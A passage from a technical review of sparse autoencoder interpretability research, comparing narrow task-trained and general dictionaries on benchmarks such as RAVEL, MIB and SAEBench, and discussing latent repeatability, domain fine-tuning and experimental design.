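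Adding a continent latent to such a dictionary does not lower the loss either. The penalty reduces the strength of the combined France latent by $\lambda/2$, which leaves an error of that length along $(w_{\text{France}} + w_{\text{Europe}})/\sqrt2$. The part of the error that lies along the Europe direction has length

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.35\,\lambda$$

A latent lowers the loss only if the component it reconstructs is longer than $\lambda/2$. Since $0.35\lambda$ is shorter, a Europe latent would stay inactive on Paris whatever the size of the penalty. More European cities in the training data would not change this, because the latent would not lower the loss on any of them.

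If latents encode country and continent together, an experimenter cannot use them to move Paris to Asia while keeping it in France. A search for country latents should then find some with high cause and low isolation scores, and a search for continent latents should find nothing useful. The RAVEL scores fit this prediction but don't establish the mechanism. The cause score was even lower for language than for continent, and country does not strictly determine language.

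Narrow training could make the problem worse. Broad text mentions Europe without any particular country, in phrases such as "European winters", so a Europe latent is useful in a general dictionary even if it is inactive on Paris. An SAE trained only on city names has no such phrases in its training data. Pairs that differ only in continent would help, but few exist.

All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, which suggests that Llama2-7B ties the two together. If so, no dictionary could fully separate them. The same limit does not seem to apply to continents. Multi-task DAS changed the continent of unseen cities 69 per cent of the time and preserved the other attributes 92 per cent of the time, so the model has a subspace that carries the continent largely separately from the other attributes.

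If this kind of merging were the main cause of low scores, a loss that reduces it should raise them. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) adds a term to the BatchTopK SAE loss that reduces both splitting and absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general latent's role. The RAVEL score stayed about the same. Either the reduction was too small to matter for these attributes, or something else kept the score low.

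### General dictionaries with a better selection rule

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) avoids one weakness of the RAVEL comparison, which selected latents with a classifier. Mueller and colleagues instead selected latents with a mask trained on the results of about 30,000 interventions, and they selected neurons and principal components the same way. Their SAEs were general dictionaries from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. MIB kept the SAEs' reconstruction error in the activation and gave DAS a subspace with an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions.

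MIB uses only cities and only three of their attributes. The score is the share of interventions that produce the expected answer. Half of the base prompts ask about the target attribute, which should change, and half ask about another attribute, which should not. The table gives the score at the best layer for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1 8B:

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
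|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Raw neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

On Gemma, the SAE latents matched neurons for continent and language but scored nine points lower for country, where they did no better than swapping the whole activation. On Llama, they scored lower than neurons for all three attributes. The masks for latents and neurons came from the same training procedure, so an unsuitable selection rule cannot easily explain why the latents failed to improve on neurons.

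The high scores for continent should be interpreted with some caution because there are only six continents. If a quarter of the city pairs share a continent, an intervention that does nothing gives the expected answer on a quarter of the continent prompts and on all the other prompts, for an average score of 62.5.

SAE latents also did poorly on MIB's multiple-choice tasks. In Gemma, on the simpler task, the best-layer scores for the position of the correct answer were 65 for latents, 84 for neurons and 93 for DAS. On two-digit addition, even DAS scored only 65 for the carry in Llama, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent a carry at all.

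### Why the two sets of scores cannot be subtracted

Averaged over the three attributes, the general SAE for Gemma scores 62 in MIB, compared with 48.6 for the narrow SAEs in RAVEL's entity split. This difference doesn't measure the benefit of general training, because the benchmarks also differ. Swapping the whole activation, which involves no dictionary or selection, scores 40.5 in RAVEL's entity split and 58 in MIB.

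The two comparisons differ in most respects. RAVEL's average includes verbs and occupations, on which even multi-task DAS does poorly, while MIB's covers only three attributes of cities. The comparisons also use different models, rules for choosing latents, and treatments of reconstruction error. MIB's version of DAS is slightly different too, because it also trains on prompts about other attributes, as multi-task DAS does.

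The RAVEL SAE scores about eight points above the whole-activation baseline and the Gemma SAE about four, but these margins don't isolate the effect of the training data, because the baseline itself depends on how often two entities share a value and how much of the entity's information sits at the chosen token. Measuring that effect would require training a narrow and a general SAE on the same layer of the same model and testing both with the same masks and prompts, which neither benchmark does.

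SAEBench offers a better baseline. It tests many general dictionaries on RAVEL prompts with learned masks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a disentanglement score of 0.706 for a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, SAEs trained on only 50 million tokens reached 0.717. Karvonen and colleagues used a supervised method as an upper reference. It scored 0.87, but they trained it for ten passes through the data and trained the SAE masks for two.

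The gap of about 0.16 is far larger than the noise. Chanin repeated the evaluation with different random seeds and found that a difference of 0.004 between two single runs is reliable for the disentanglement score. The cause score is much noisier and needs a difference of 0.075. But beating 0.71 would not be enough to show that a narrow SAE's directions are useful, because the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues also beat it.

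### Country and continent in GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran a smaller early study, *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, that tested only the entailed pair. They trained masks on four public SAEs to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. Because GPT-2 Small is poor at geography, they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept 40 cities with single-token names for which the model gave the correct country and continent.

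DAS scored between 94 and 96 at layers 1 and 5, and neurons scored between 71 and 73. The best dictionary, a TopK SAE from OpenAI, scored between 70 and 73. The other three dictionaries scored below the neurons at every layer tested. Reconstruction error caused part of their shortfall. At layer 1, passing the activations through a basic SAE without swapping anything left only about half of the model's answers correct, compared with 95 per cent for the TopK SAE.

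The separate accuracies suggest that even a score of 73 may reflect no separation between country and continent. With the TopK SAE at layer 1, swapping the country latents changed the country in 95 per cent of cases but preserved the continent in only 51 per cent. Swapping the continent latents preserved the country in 97 per cent of cases but gave the right continent in only 49 per cent. Neurons gave almost the same figures, with masks that swapped 89 per cent of them to change the country and 12 per cent to change the continent. If two of the 40 cities share a continent about half the time, swapping everything in the country test and nothing in the continent test would produce nearly the same scores.

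The DAS result shows that GPT-2 has separate directions for the two attributes, at least for these cities. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that an SAE whose latents spanned those directions could do equally well. However, the test pairs came from the same 40 cities as the training pairs, so the scores do not show that the DAS directions would work on other cities. On the unseen cities in RAVEL, multi-task DAS averaged 73 across all six attributes.

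Two of the four SAEs had an extra loss term that penalised changes to the model's output. This makes the loss depend on what the model uses, but it did not help here. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) later found the same on a larger model, where SAEs trained this way scored notably lower on RAVEL than ordinary ones. Adding such a term only for a short final stage of training improved the RAVEL scores of ReLU-based SAEs but lowered those of TopK-based ones. To preserve the output, the latents must together contain the right information, but country and continent need not be in different latents.

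### Later entries

The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task invited researchers to improve on MIB's results. Only one team submitted entries for causal variables, and both were nonlinear extensions of DAS. On Llama-3.1 8B, the simpler one raised the best-layer score from 83 to 89 for continent and from 70 to 79 for language, in addition to the gain for country. Arad and colleagues received no entry that used an SAE, so the competition did not test whether narrow training would improve on MIB's general dictionaries.

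*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) introduces a method for finding the part of an activation that carries a variable, and tests it on the three city attributes using MIB's procedure. The method scored below plain DAS for every attribute on both models, but beat the other published methods in five of the six comparisons.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) is the closest later test of training on the attribute prompts themselves, but it uses a different kind of dictionary, a mixture of factor analysers. This groups activations into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation around it. The researchers fitted the mixture to the prompts in MIB's training set without the attribute labels, then selected components with the same kind of learned mask that MIB uses for SAEs. Across the city and multiple-choice tasks, the mixture consistently beat the unsupervised methods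 and was often competitive with the supervised ones.

This result is encouraging for narrow training, because the method learned its components from task prompts and needed supervision only to select them. But it changed the form of the dictionary as well as the data. A region can represent a cluster of similar cities by its centre, whereas an SAE would have to build that centre from several latents. Fitting an SAE to the same prompts, or the mixture to web text, would help show which change produced the improvement.

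## Whether narrow dictionaries hold up outside their training data

A narrow dictionary may capture patterns in its training prompts rather than the model's general representations. If the prompts follow a few templates, for example, an SAE can lower its loss by learning a latent that activates only for French cities at the start of one template. Swapping that latent might change the country in the model's answer on similar prompts but have no effect in a news article, even if the model represents the country the same way in both.

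Researchers can test this objection in three ways. They can try the dictionary on new examples of the same task, such as cities missing from the training data. They can look for the same variable in other kinds of text. They can also train a second dictionary from a different random seed and check whether it contains the same latents.

The narrow dictionaries in the earlier experiments were mostly tested on new examples of their own task. The GPT-2 task SAEs gave good reconstructions on a new sentence template. The entity SAEs of Huang and colleagues scored about the same on unseen prompts as on unseen entities, though both scores were poor.

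The objection still applies when latents are readable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still predict well when each latent would be active. But SAEs trained on this network from different seeds shared few latents, while SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 shared many. Training a second SAE from a different seed can therefore reveal a failure that is not apparent from good descriptions.

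### A second training run

Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

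Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent of them. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others. The rarest latents were the least likely to recur, which is a problem for anyone using SAEs to find rare variables.

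These results make it harder to claim that a dictionary is complete. O'Neill and colleagues conclude from their reconstruction results that a medical dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for its domain. If so, two medical dictionaries trained from different seeds should learn mostly the same features, which would be easy to check.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, and 52 per cent of the latents recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs, while about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent of the runs. Smaller dictionaries and a looser matching rule, which compared only decoder directions, may partly explain the higher agreement. The share of unstable latents fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

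Both studies found that TopK SAEs are less repeatable than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and that repeatability falls as $k$ rises. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the share of unstable latents rose from 5 per cent at $k = 32$ to 12 per cent at $k = 80$. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 had almost none, but it explained less variance. This matters for the indirect-object experiment, where TopK SAEs gave the best edits. Those SAEs allowed only three latents to be active at a time, which probably makes them more repeatable, but there is little evidence that their latents recur across runs. Makelov and colleagues found only that latents from different runs of their vanilla task SAEs resembled each other more than expected by chance.

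An unstable latent is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents lie in a subspace that is similar from run to run. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered nearly all of the 80 in every run, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time because each run covered the same plane with different axes.

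Two dictionaries with different axes can span the same subspace, so interventions that swap many latents at once may be more repeatable than the latents themselves. Changing one attribute in isolation is less repeatable because it depends on the axes. If a city's country and language lie in the same plane, the axes may separate them in one training run but not in the next.

As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE of the original width from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. Repeated runs take less compute for a narrow dictionary than for a large general one, so this would be a practical check on task dictionaries.

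### How much data repeatable latents need

A small dataset can be enough to produce good scores but not repeatable latents. Ghosh and Mathai trained SAEs on random samples of 1, 5 or 10 per cent of 500 million activations from web text, and compared them with one trained on the full set. The SAE trained on 5 million activations recovered much of the full-data SAE's functional behaviour, meaning its reconstructions and its results on tests such as RAVEL. For one ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents, the RAVEL score was 0.657 with 5 million activations and 0.641 with 500 million. That SAE had more than 1,200 latents active at a time, far more than usual, but RAVEL scores did not rise steadily with more data in the other SAE types either.

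The share of latents that closely matched the 500-million-token SAE rose steadily. For ReLU SAEs it went from 28 per cent at 5 million tokens to 47 per cent at 50 million, and it was lower throughout for BatchTopK. These figures may overstate the match. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and Mathai print, the matching latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began with the same random weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that shared starting weights account for the apparent stability of an earlier type of SAE.

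Task datasets are often far smaller than 5 million activations. A dictionary with 16,000 latents trained on 5 million activations has about 300 activations per latent, while the entity SAEs in RAVEL had about six. Swapping a set of latents learned from a small task dataset might still have the right effect. But a small dataset is a weak basis for saying that a particular latent is a variable the model itself uses, unless the latent recurs in other runs.

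The small samples in this study were also drawn at random, which kept the variety of web text, whereas a task dataset has fewer features to learn and less variation to learn them from. The choice of activations mattered even when their number was fixed. When Ghosh and Mathai chose activations as far apart as possible, the same ReLU SAE scored 0.625 on RAVEL at 50 million tokens, compared with 0.656 for a random sample.

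Training repeatedly on a small dataset is a risky substitute for using more data. In an early experiment on physics text, Muhamed and colleagues found that several passes over a small sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics questions and instructions. They suggest that the SAE had begun to fit the sample's layout.

Repeatability also depends on how familiar the text is to the model. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia base models, using about 100 million tokens of either instruction data or text the model had generated. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, two runs shared 29 per cent of their latents when trained on the model's own text, 22 per cent when trained on either of two instruction datasets, and 13 per cent when trained on a third. The differences were smaller on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. On five other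 models, SAEs trained on ordinary web text were usually at least as repeatable as those trained on the model's own text, so repeatability does not require specially generated data. Training on thousands of prompts built from one template could also make a dictionary less repeatable, since little of a model's training text looks like that.

### The same variable in other text

Training on different text changes a dictionary more than training from a different seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The datasets include the TinyStories children's stories and three broad corpora. A latent counts as matched if its most similar latent in the other dictionary is close enough, so several latents can share a match and the figures may be slightly too high:

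| What differs between the SAEs | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed only, both on TinyStories | 56% |
| Seed only, both on OpenWebText | 55% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

The dictionaries trained on TinyStories were as repeatable across runs as those trained on OpenWebText, but they had little in common with dictionaries trained on broad text. Similar results from a second run on the same data therefore don't show that a dictionary will work on other text, which has to be tested separately. In an extreme case, a dictionary with one latent for each training prompt could come out the same in every run and still be useless on other prompts.

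Narrow training is supposed to find latents that general dictionaries lack, so the data view predicts low overlap with a general dictionary, and low overlap does not by itself count against narrow training. Researchers have to use the narrow dictionary on text it was not trained on to distinguish a newly found variable from an accident of the prompts. The chat and Pile dictionaries for Qwen each reconstructed their own kind of text better, but that does not show whether a given latent keeps its meaning on other text.

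Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) tested this more directly in *Explanations that Transfer*, a study of medical search, though on a different kind of model. They trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to match questions with documents. The training data came from one medical collection, and the loss included a contrastive term that drew each question's latents towards those of its relevant documents. They tested the SAEs on five collections that were not in the training data.

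For one embedding model, searching with 256 active SAE latents instead of the original embeddings raised the ranking score on the training collection's test questions from 53.1 to 60.5 out of 100. The score fell on three of the five unseen collections and rose slightly on the other two. With a stronger embedding model, it fell on all five, in one case from 32.9 to 26.4. The SAEs had partly adapted to their training collection, even though the other collections were also medical or biological.

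The latents' meanings partly carried over to other collections. A language model wrote a description of each latent from the training collection, then used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.44 on the training collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the others. Smaller dictionaries did at least as well as larger ones on every collection, which fits the concern that dictionaries trained on narrow data use spare latents for details of the training text. Bouchacourt and Brison did not intervene on a language model, so their results cover what the latents respond to but not what they control.

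Even a general dictionary can fail to transfer if researchers choose its latents on narrow data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma Scope dictionaries for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from the supplied text. They used 2,000 reading-comprehension questions to choose the latents. The best latents were right about 80 per cent of the time on new questions from the same dataset, compared with about 90 per cent for a linear probe. Results for both latents and probes varied widely on yes/no questions, equations with missing values, and questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people.

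The dictionary contained good latents for some of the tasks on which the chosen ones failed, but selection on the reading-comprehension data had picked out others. Combining several of the chosen latents did no better on other tasks than using the best single one. These results could mean that the model has no single variable for answerability, or that the selection data were too narrow to identify it. A task-specific SAE uses narrow data for both training and latent selection. If it fails on other text, choosing its latents again with examples of that text would help show which stage caused the failure.

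### Wider dictionaries and oversampling

Researchers have proposed several ways to cover a domain without giving up general text. They have tested two of these, wider general dictionaries and fine-tuning on retrieved text, by changing activations and measuring the effect. The evidence for oversampling a domain and for adding a second SAE comes only from classification and reconstruction tests.

A wider general SAE needs no choice of domain, but its size grows quickly. With activations of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama2-7B, each latent has 8,192 weights in the encoder and decoder. Under the rule of Templeton and colleagues, an SAE needs a billion latents to capture a concept found once in a billion tokens. Those latents would have about 8 trillion weights, more than a thousand times as many as Llama2-7B. Smaller increases in width do help with interventions. In the name-pattern task of Venhoff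 and colleagues, two-latent edits succeeded about five times as often with the wider dictionary, though still far less often than supervised edits. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs are less repeatable.

Oversampling keeps the dictionary's width fixed and adds domain text to the general mix. It requires a new training run for each domain. In an early, informal report from 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues oversampled synthetic biology text, then trained classifiers on the latents to flag harmful requests in that field. Oversampling improved the classifiers on every test set except the one written by people.

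That exception matters because the added text and the other test sets were all synthetic, so the dictionary may have learned the style of synthetic text along with the biology. Bricken and colleagues found that one influential latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, and those instructions were more common in the harmless examples. The earlier calculation suggests that a rare feature needs only a tiny share of the training mix to get a latent, so a small amount of varied, naturally written text might be better than a large amount of synthetic text.

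### Fine-tuning on retrieved text

Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned a general SAE on domain text retrieved from the web corpus OpenWebText. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from research papers and used a retrieval model to find passages with similar meaning, which gave 13.9 million tokens. The experiments took under 12 hours on four GPUs.

At the same L0, the specialised SAE preserved the model's predictions better than one fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText, both on physics papers and on a set of physics questions and instructions. Retrieving training passages by shared keywords instead of meaning worked fairly well on the papers but much less well on the questions. A good retrieval method can apparently turn a small, narrow sample into training data varied enough for the SAE to transfer to other formats.

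They also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$ of $N$. The tilted loss is close to the average loss when $t$ is near zero and close to the largest single loss when $t$ is very large. Training with it gave broader latents that covered more rare words and were easier to describe. Muhamed and colleagues consider these latents better for detecting concepts but worse for precise control, which makes them less suitable for isolating a causal variable.

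The causal test used a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. Muhamed and colleagues trained it on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then removed the latents that contributed most to predicting gender and tested the classifier on a balanced set. The specialised SAEs came from fine-tuning on 8 million tokens, retrieved with only five biographies as examples. The table gives accuracy for whichever combination of gender and profession did worst, which was 24.4 per cent before any latents were removed:

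| Dictionary | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

This comes close to an isolation test, because removing gender must leave profession intact. At full width, fine-tuning improved the result by 12.5 percentage points, but most of that advantage disappeared once the classifier was retrained, so the general dictionary had already separated gender from profession fairly well. The gain was much larger and more lasting for the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, as the data view predicts when latents are scarce. But the researchers made the small general dictionary by discarding seven-eighths of a larger one, which is worse than training a small one properly. They also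 used labelled examples to decide how many latents to remove, and measured a classifier's output instead of the model's own answers.

### A second dictionary for the error

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) left the general SAE unchanged and trained a small second SAE on its reconstruction error. If the general SAE reconstructs a domain activation $h$ as $\hat h$, the second SAE learns an estimate $\hat e$ of the error $h - \hat h$, and the combined reconstruction is $\hat h + \hat e$. They gave the second SAE 1,024 latents, with about five active at a time, and trained it on a billion tokens for each domain.

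On Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the share of variance explained from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry and from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian text. Many of the new latents had no close equivalent in the general SAE. For a latent that responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, the most similar general latents concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. For speeches at the United Nations, Koriagin and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives:

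| Method | Variance explained, UN speeches | Variance explained, web text | L0, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE only | 0.693 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Second SAE for the error | 0.774 | 0.719 | 50 |
| 1,024 new latents in the same SAE | 0.774 | 0.716 | 52 |
| Whole SAE fine-tuned on the speeches | 0.850 | 0.515 | 81 |

Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave the best results on the speeches but badly damaged performance on web text. Adding new latents to the general SAE and training only those worked almost as well as training a second SAE. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training extra latents on domain text while keeping the old ones fixed, and less from fitting the error separately.

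The method is poorly suited to small task datasets. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, the second SAE could lower the variance explained on general text by up to 31 per cent, probably because its latents activated when they should not have.

Koriagin and colleagues report no interventions, and there is reason to expect that interventions would give mixed results. A second SAE can supply a variable that the general dictionary missed, but it is less likely to separate two variables that the general dictionary merged. If one latent already reconstructs both a city's country and its continent, little of either remains in the reconstruction error for the second SAE to learn, and the merged latent stays in place.

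## Whether the data or the loss matters more

A strong form of the data view is that the choice of training data matters as much as the loss function for locating a causal variable. The main experiments cannot test this, because each leaves out part of the comparison. The GPT-2 study compared losses only on task prompts, the refusal study compared chat data with web text for only one type of SAE, and RAVEL trained no dictionary on web text.

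### A fair comparison

Testing the claim takes at least two training sets and two losses, in every combination. "Loss" here includes the rule that enforces sparsity, such as TopK. Let $Y(d,\ell)$ be the disentanglement score of a dictionary trained on data $d$ with loss $\ell$, averaged over several training runs. Swapping web text for task data changes the score by

$$D_\ell = Y(\text{task},\ell) - Y(\text{web},\ell)$$

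and swapping the vanilla loss for TopK changes it by

$$L_d = Y(d,\text{TopK}) - Y(d,\text{vanilla})$$

The data matter as much as the loss if $D$ and $L$ are about the same size. But each has a single size only if it does not depend on the other choice. The interaction measures how much it does:

$$I = L_{\text{task}} - L_{\text{web}} = D_{\text{TopK}} - D_{\text{vanilla}}$$

Comparing the effects of the data and the loss requires keeping everything else fixed, including the model, layer, width, L0, number of training tokens and rule for selecting latents. Some of these, such as L0, are hard to hold constant. Ghosh and Mathai trained two BatchTopK SAEs on 5 million web activations each, with both set to average 80 active latents. On ordinary text, the SAE trained on a random sample had an L0 of 80, but the one trained on activations chosen to be far apart had an L0 of only 51. Those activations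 were about 29 per cent longer on average, so the SAE probably learned a threshold too high for ordinary ones. Researchers therefore need to match L0 on the test prompts as well as in training.

Pairs also make it difficult to count training examples. Training uses half of RAVEL's cities, which is 1,776. In one sentence template, they give 1,776 activations but more than three million ordered pairs. Matching the number of training vectors would leave the paired dictionary with far less variety, so it is fairer to match the number of distinct activations. Dictionaries should also be tested at more than one width, because a width that suits web text can leave thousands of spare latents on a narrow task.

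Even then, the answer applies only to the options compared. For example, a comparison might change the data a lot, by moving from web pages to prompts about cities, but change the loss only a little, by moving from BatchTopK to JumpReLU.

### When neither deserves the credit

The scores in this table are invented. In this example, TopK helps only on task data:

| Invented scores | Web text | Task data |
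|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| TopK | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Changing both the data and the loss raises the score by 0.20. Changing only the data raises it by 0.03, and changing only the loss doesn't raise it. The interaction is therefore 0.17, so most of the gain requires both changes. Whichever change a researcher makes second seems to account for most of the gain, because the loss adds 0.17 after the data has changed and the data adds 0.20 after the loss has changed.

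Averaged over the two orders, the data accounts for 0.115 of the gain and the loss for 0.085. These figures add up to the total, but they are a poor guide to what to do, because changing only the data would gain 0.03 and changing only the loss would gain nothing.

The GPT-2 experiment on indirect objects filled every cell of such a table except TopK on web text. In the invented example, with the other three scores fixed, a score of 0.72 in that cell would mean that the loss adds 0.17 and the data adds 0.03, whichever is changed first. A score of 0.55 would mean that TopK helps only when trained on task data.

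### How far the loss moves the score

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the same 500 million tokens, in the same order, at several widths and levels of sparsity. On the RAVEL prompts, every other type beat the ReLU SAE. The Matryoshka SAE scored best in the usual L0 range. It trains nested groups of latents so that the smaller groups have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Scores tended to be higher when L0 was above 400, well outside the usual range.

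Ghosh and Mathai give exact scores for four of these types, using SAEBench's training and evaluation code. The SAEs learned from 500 million web activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Latents and target L0 | ReLU | JumpReLU | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents, L0 of 80 | 0.484 | 0.572 | 0.573 | 0.560 |
| 16,384 latents, L0 of 160 | 0.521 | 0.604 | 0.619 | 0.610 |
| 65,536 latents, L0 of 80 | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.607 |
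| 65,536 latents, L0 of 160 | 0.580 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.624 |

At the smaller width, replacing ReLU with one of the three newer SAE types raises the score by up to 0.10. At the larger width the gain is at most 0.05, but the ReLU SAEs there had L0s of 107 and 220, which probably helped them. The three newer types always score within 0.025 of one another.

L0 can matter more than the type of SAE. With 16,384 latents, the ReLU score rises from 0.484 at an L0 of 84 to 0.641 at an L0 of about 1,290. That gain of 0.157 is larger than any difference between types in the table, so comparing losses without matching L0 may mostly measure the effect of L0.

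The same study also compared random samples with spread-out ones, which is a small change of data. Using the spread-out sample instead of the random one raised the score at all three sample sizes for the sparsest ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents, but lowered it at all three for the BatchTopK SAE with a target L0 of 80. The effect of the data therefore depended on the loss, at least in these single training runs. Changing the data moved the score by 0.005 to 0.045, while replacing ReLU with BatchTopK raised it by 0.078 to 0.181.

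The loss mattered more in this comparison, but both samples came from the same web text. Switching to task prompts would change the data much more and could have a much larger effect. L0 also differed between the samples.

A more radical change of method improved results without task data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduces BeFOND, a dictionary with no encoder. It repeatedly adjusts the latents for each activation, so that a latent that already explains part of the activation weakens overlapping ones. With 524,288 latents and 50 million tokens of the Pile, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. Its cause score was 0.800, compared with 0.719 for BatchTopK, and its isolation score was 0.854, compared with 0.776.

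A dictionary trained on general text came fairly close to SAEBench's supervised reference, which scored 0.87. This is evidence against the view that general text contains too few examples, at least for cities and Nobel laureates. BeFOND's learning rule also compensates for the fact that rarer features' directions are ordinarily slower to learn. A better training method may therefore provide some of the benefit that the data view expects from narrower text.

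However, the comparison did not match L0, and BeFOND changes much more than the loss. The test is also lenient, since partly random dictionaries scored well on it.

### How the choice of latents can mislead

All these scores depend on which latents the experimenter swaps. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical test of how latents vary with the answer selected 39 latents for the task. Zeroing the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability, but zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Zeroing the 23rd changed the activation only about a quarter as much.

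Suppose two dictionaries both contain this influential latent, and a benchmark swaps the ten highest-ranked latents in each. If 22 latents that vary with the answer without affecting it rank above the influential one in the general dictionary, but only five do in the narrow dictionary, the benchmark swaps the influential latent only in the narrow dictionary. Narrow training would then appear to have produced a better latent, although both dictionaries have the same one. The error could also favor the general dictionary, since a repeated template can create many latents that vary with the answer without affecting it.

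A more direct way to rank latents is to estimate what an intervention would do. For a planned change $\Delta(h)$ to the activation, the estimate is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\big]$$

where $F$ is the model output of interest, such as the log-probability of "Turkish", and $\nabla F(h)$ is its gradient. The estimate needs one backward pass per prompt. Across four models, the gradient predicted the correct direction of change for 91 to 97 per cent of the single-latent removals that had any effect. A linear probe was right for 17 to 35 per cent. The probe's figures are so low partly because it read only the last token, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

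Sets of latents chosen with this estimate had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights, for every model and task. But latents with a large effect can also affect unrelated behavior, and the estimate became unreliable for very large changes. A fairer comparison of dictionaries would train masks on both cause and isolation, limit the number of latents the masks can swap, and repeat the test with a second selection rule. If the ranking of the dictionaries changes under the second rule, the first result depended at least partly on how the latents were selected.

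### An experiment that would decide

The deciding experiment would train dictionaries on general text, attribute prompts and counterfactual pairs. The prompts and pairs should use the same sentences, with the prompts supplying single activations and the pairs supplying difference vectors. Any gap between their results would then come from the pairing rather than from more varied text. With four types of SAE (ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) and five seeds for each combination of dataset and SAE type, the experiment would need 60 dictionaries at each width.

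A contrastive loss does not fit this grid because its comparison examples are part of both the data and the loss. Zehavi and colleagues, for instance, tried variants that used different texts as negatives. It would be better to test such a loss separately, with the same sentences and labels throughout.

The intervention also has to suit each dictionary. One trained on single activations can use the usual swap that keeps the reconstruction error. One trained on differences has to encode the difference between the source $h'$ and the base $h$:

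$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_D\big[m \odot z(h'-h)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the encoder, $m$ is a mask that is 1 for the chosen latents and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

The test should use cities and sentence templates that are both absent from training, whereas each of RAVEL's splits holds out only one of the two. It should report cause and isolation as separate scores. Indirect objects would be a useful second task because their attributes vary almost independently.

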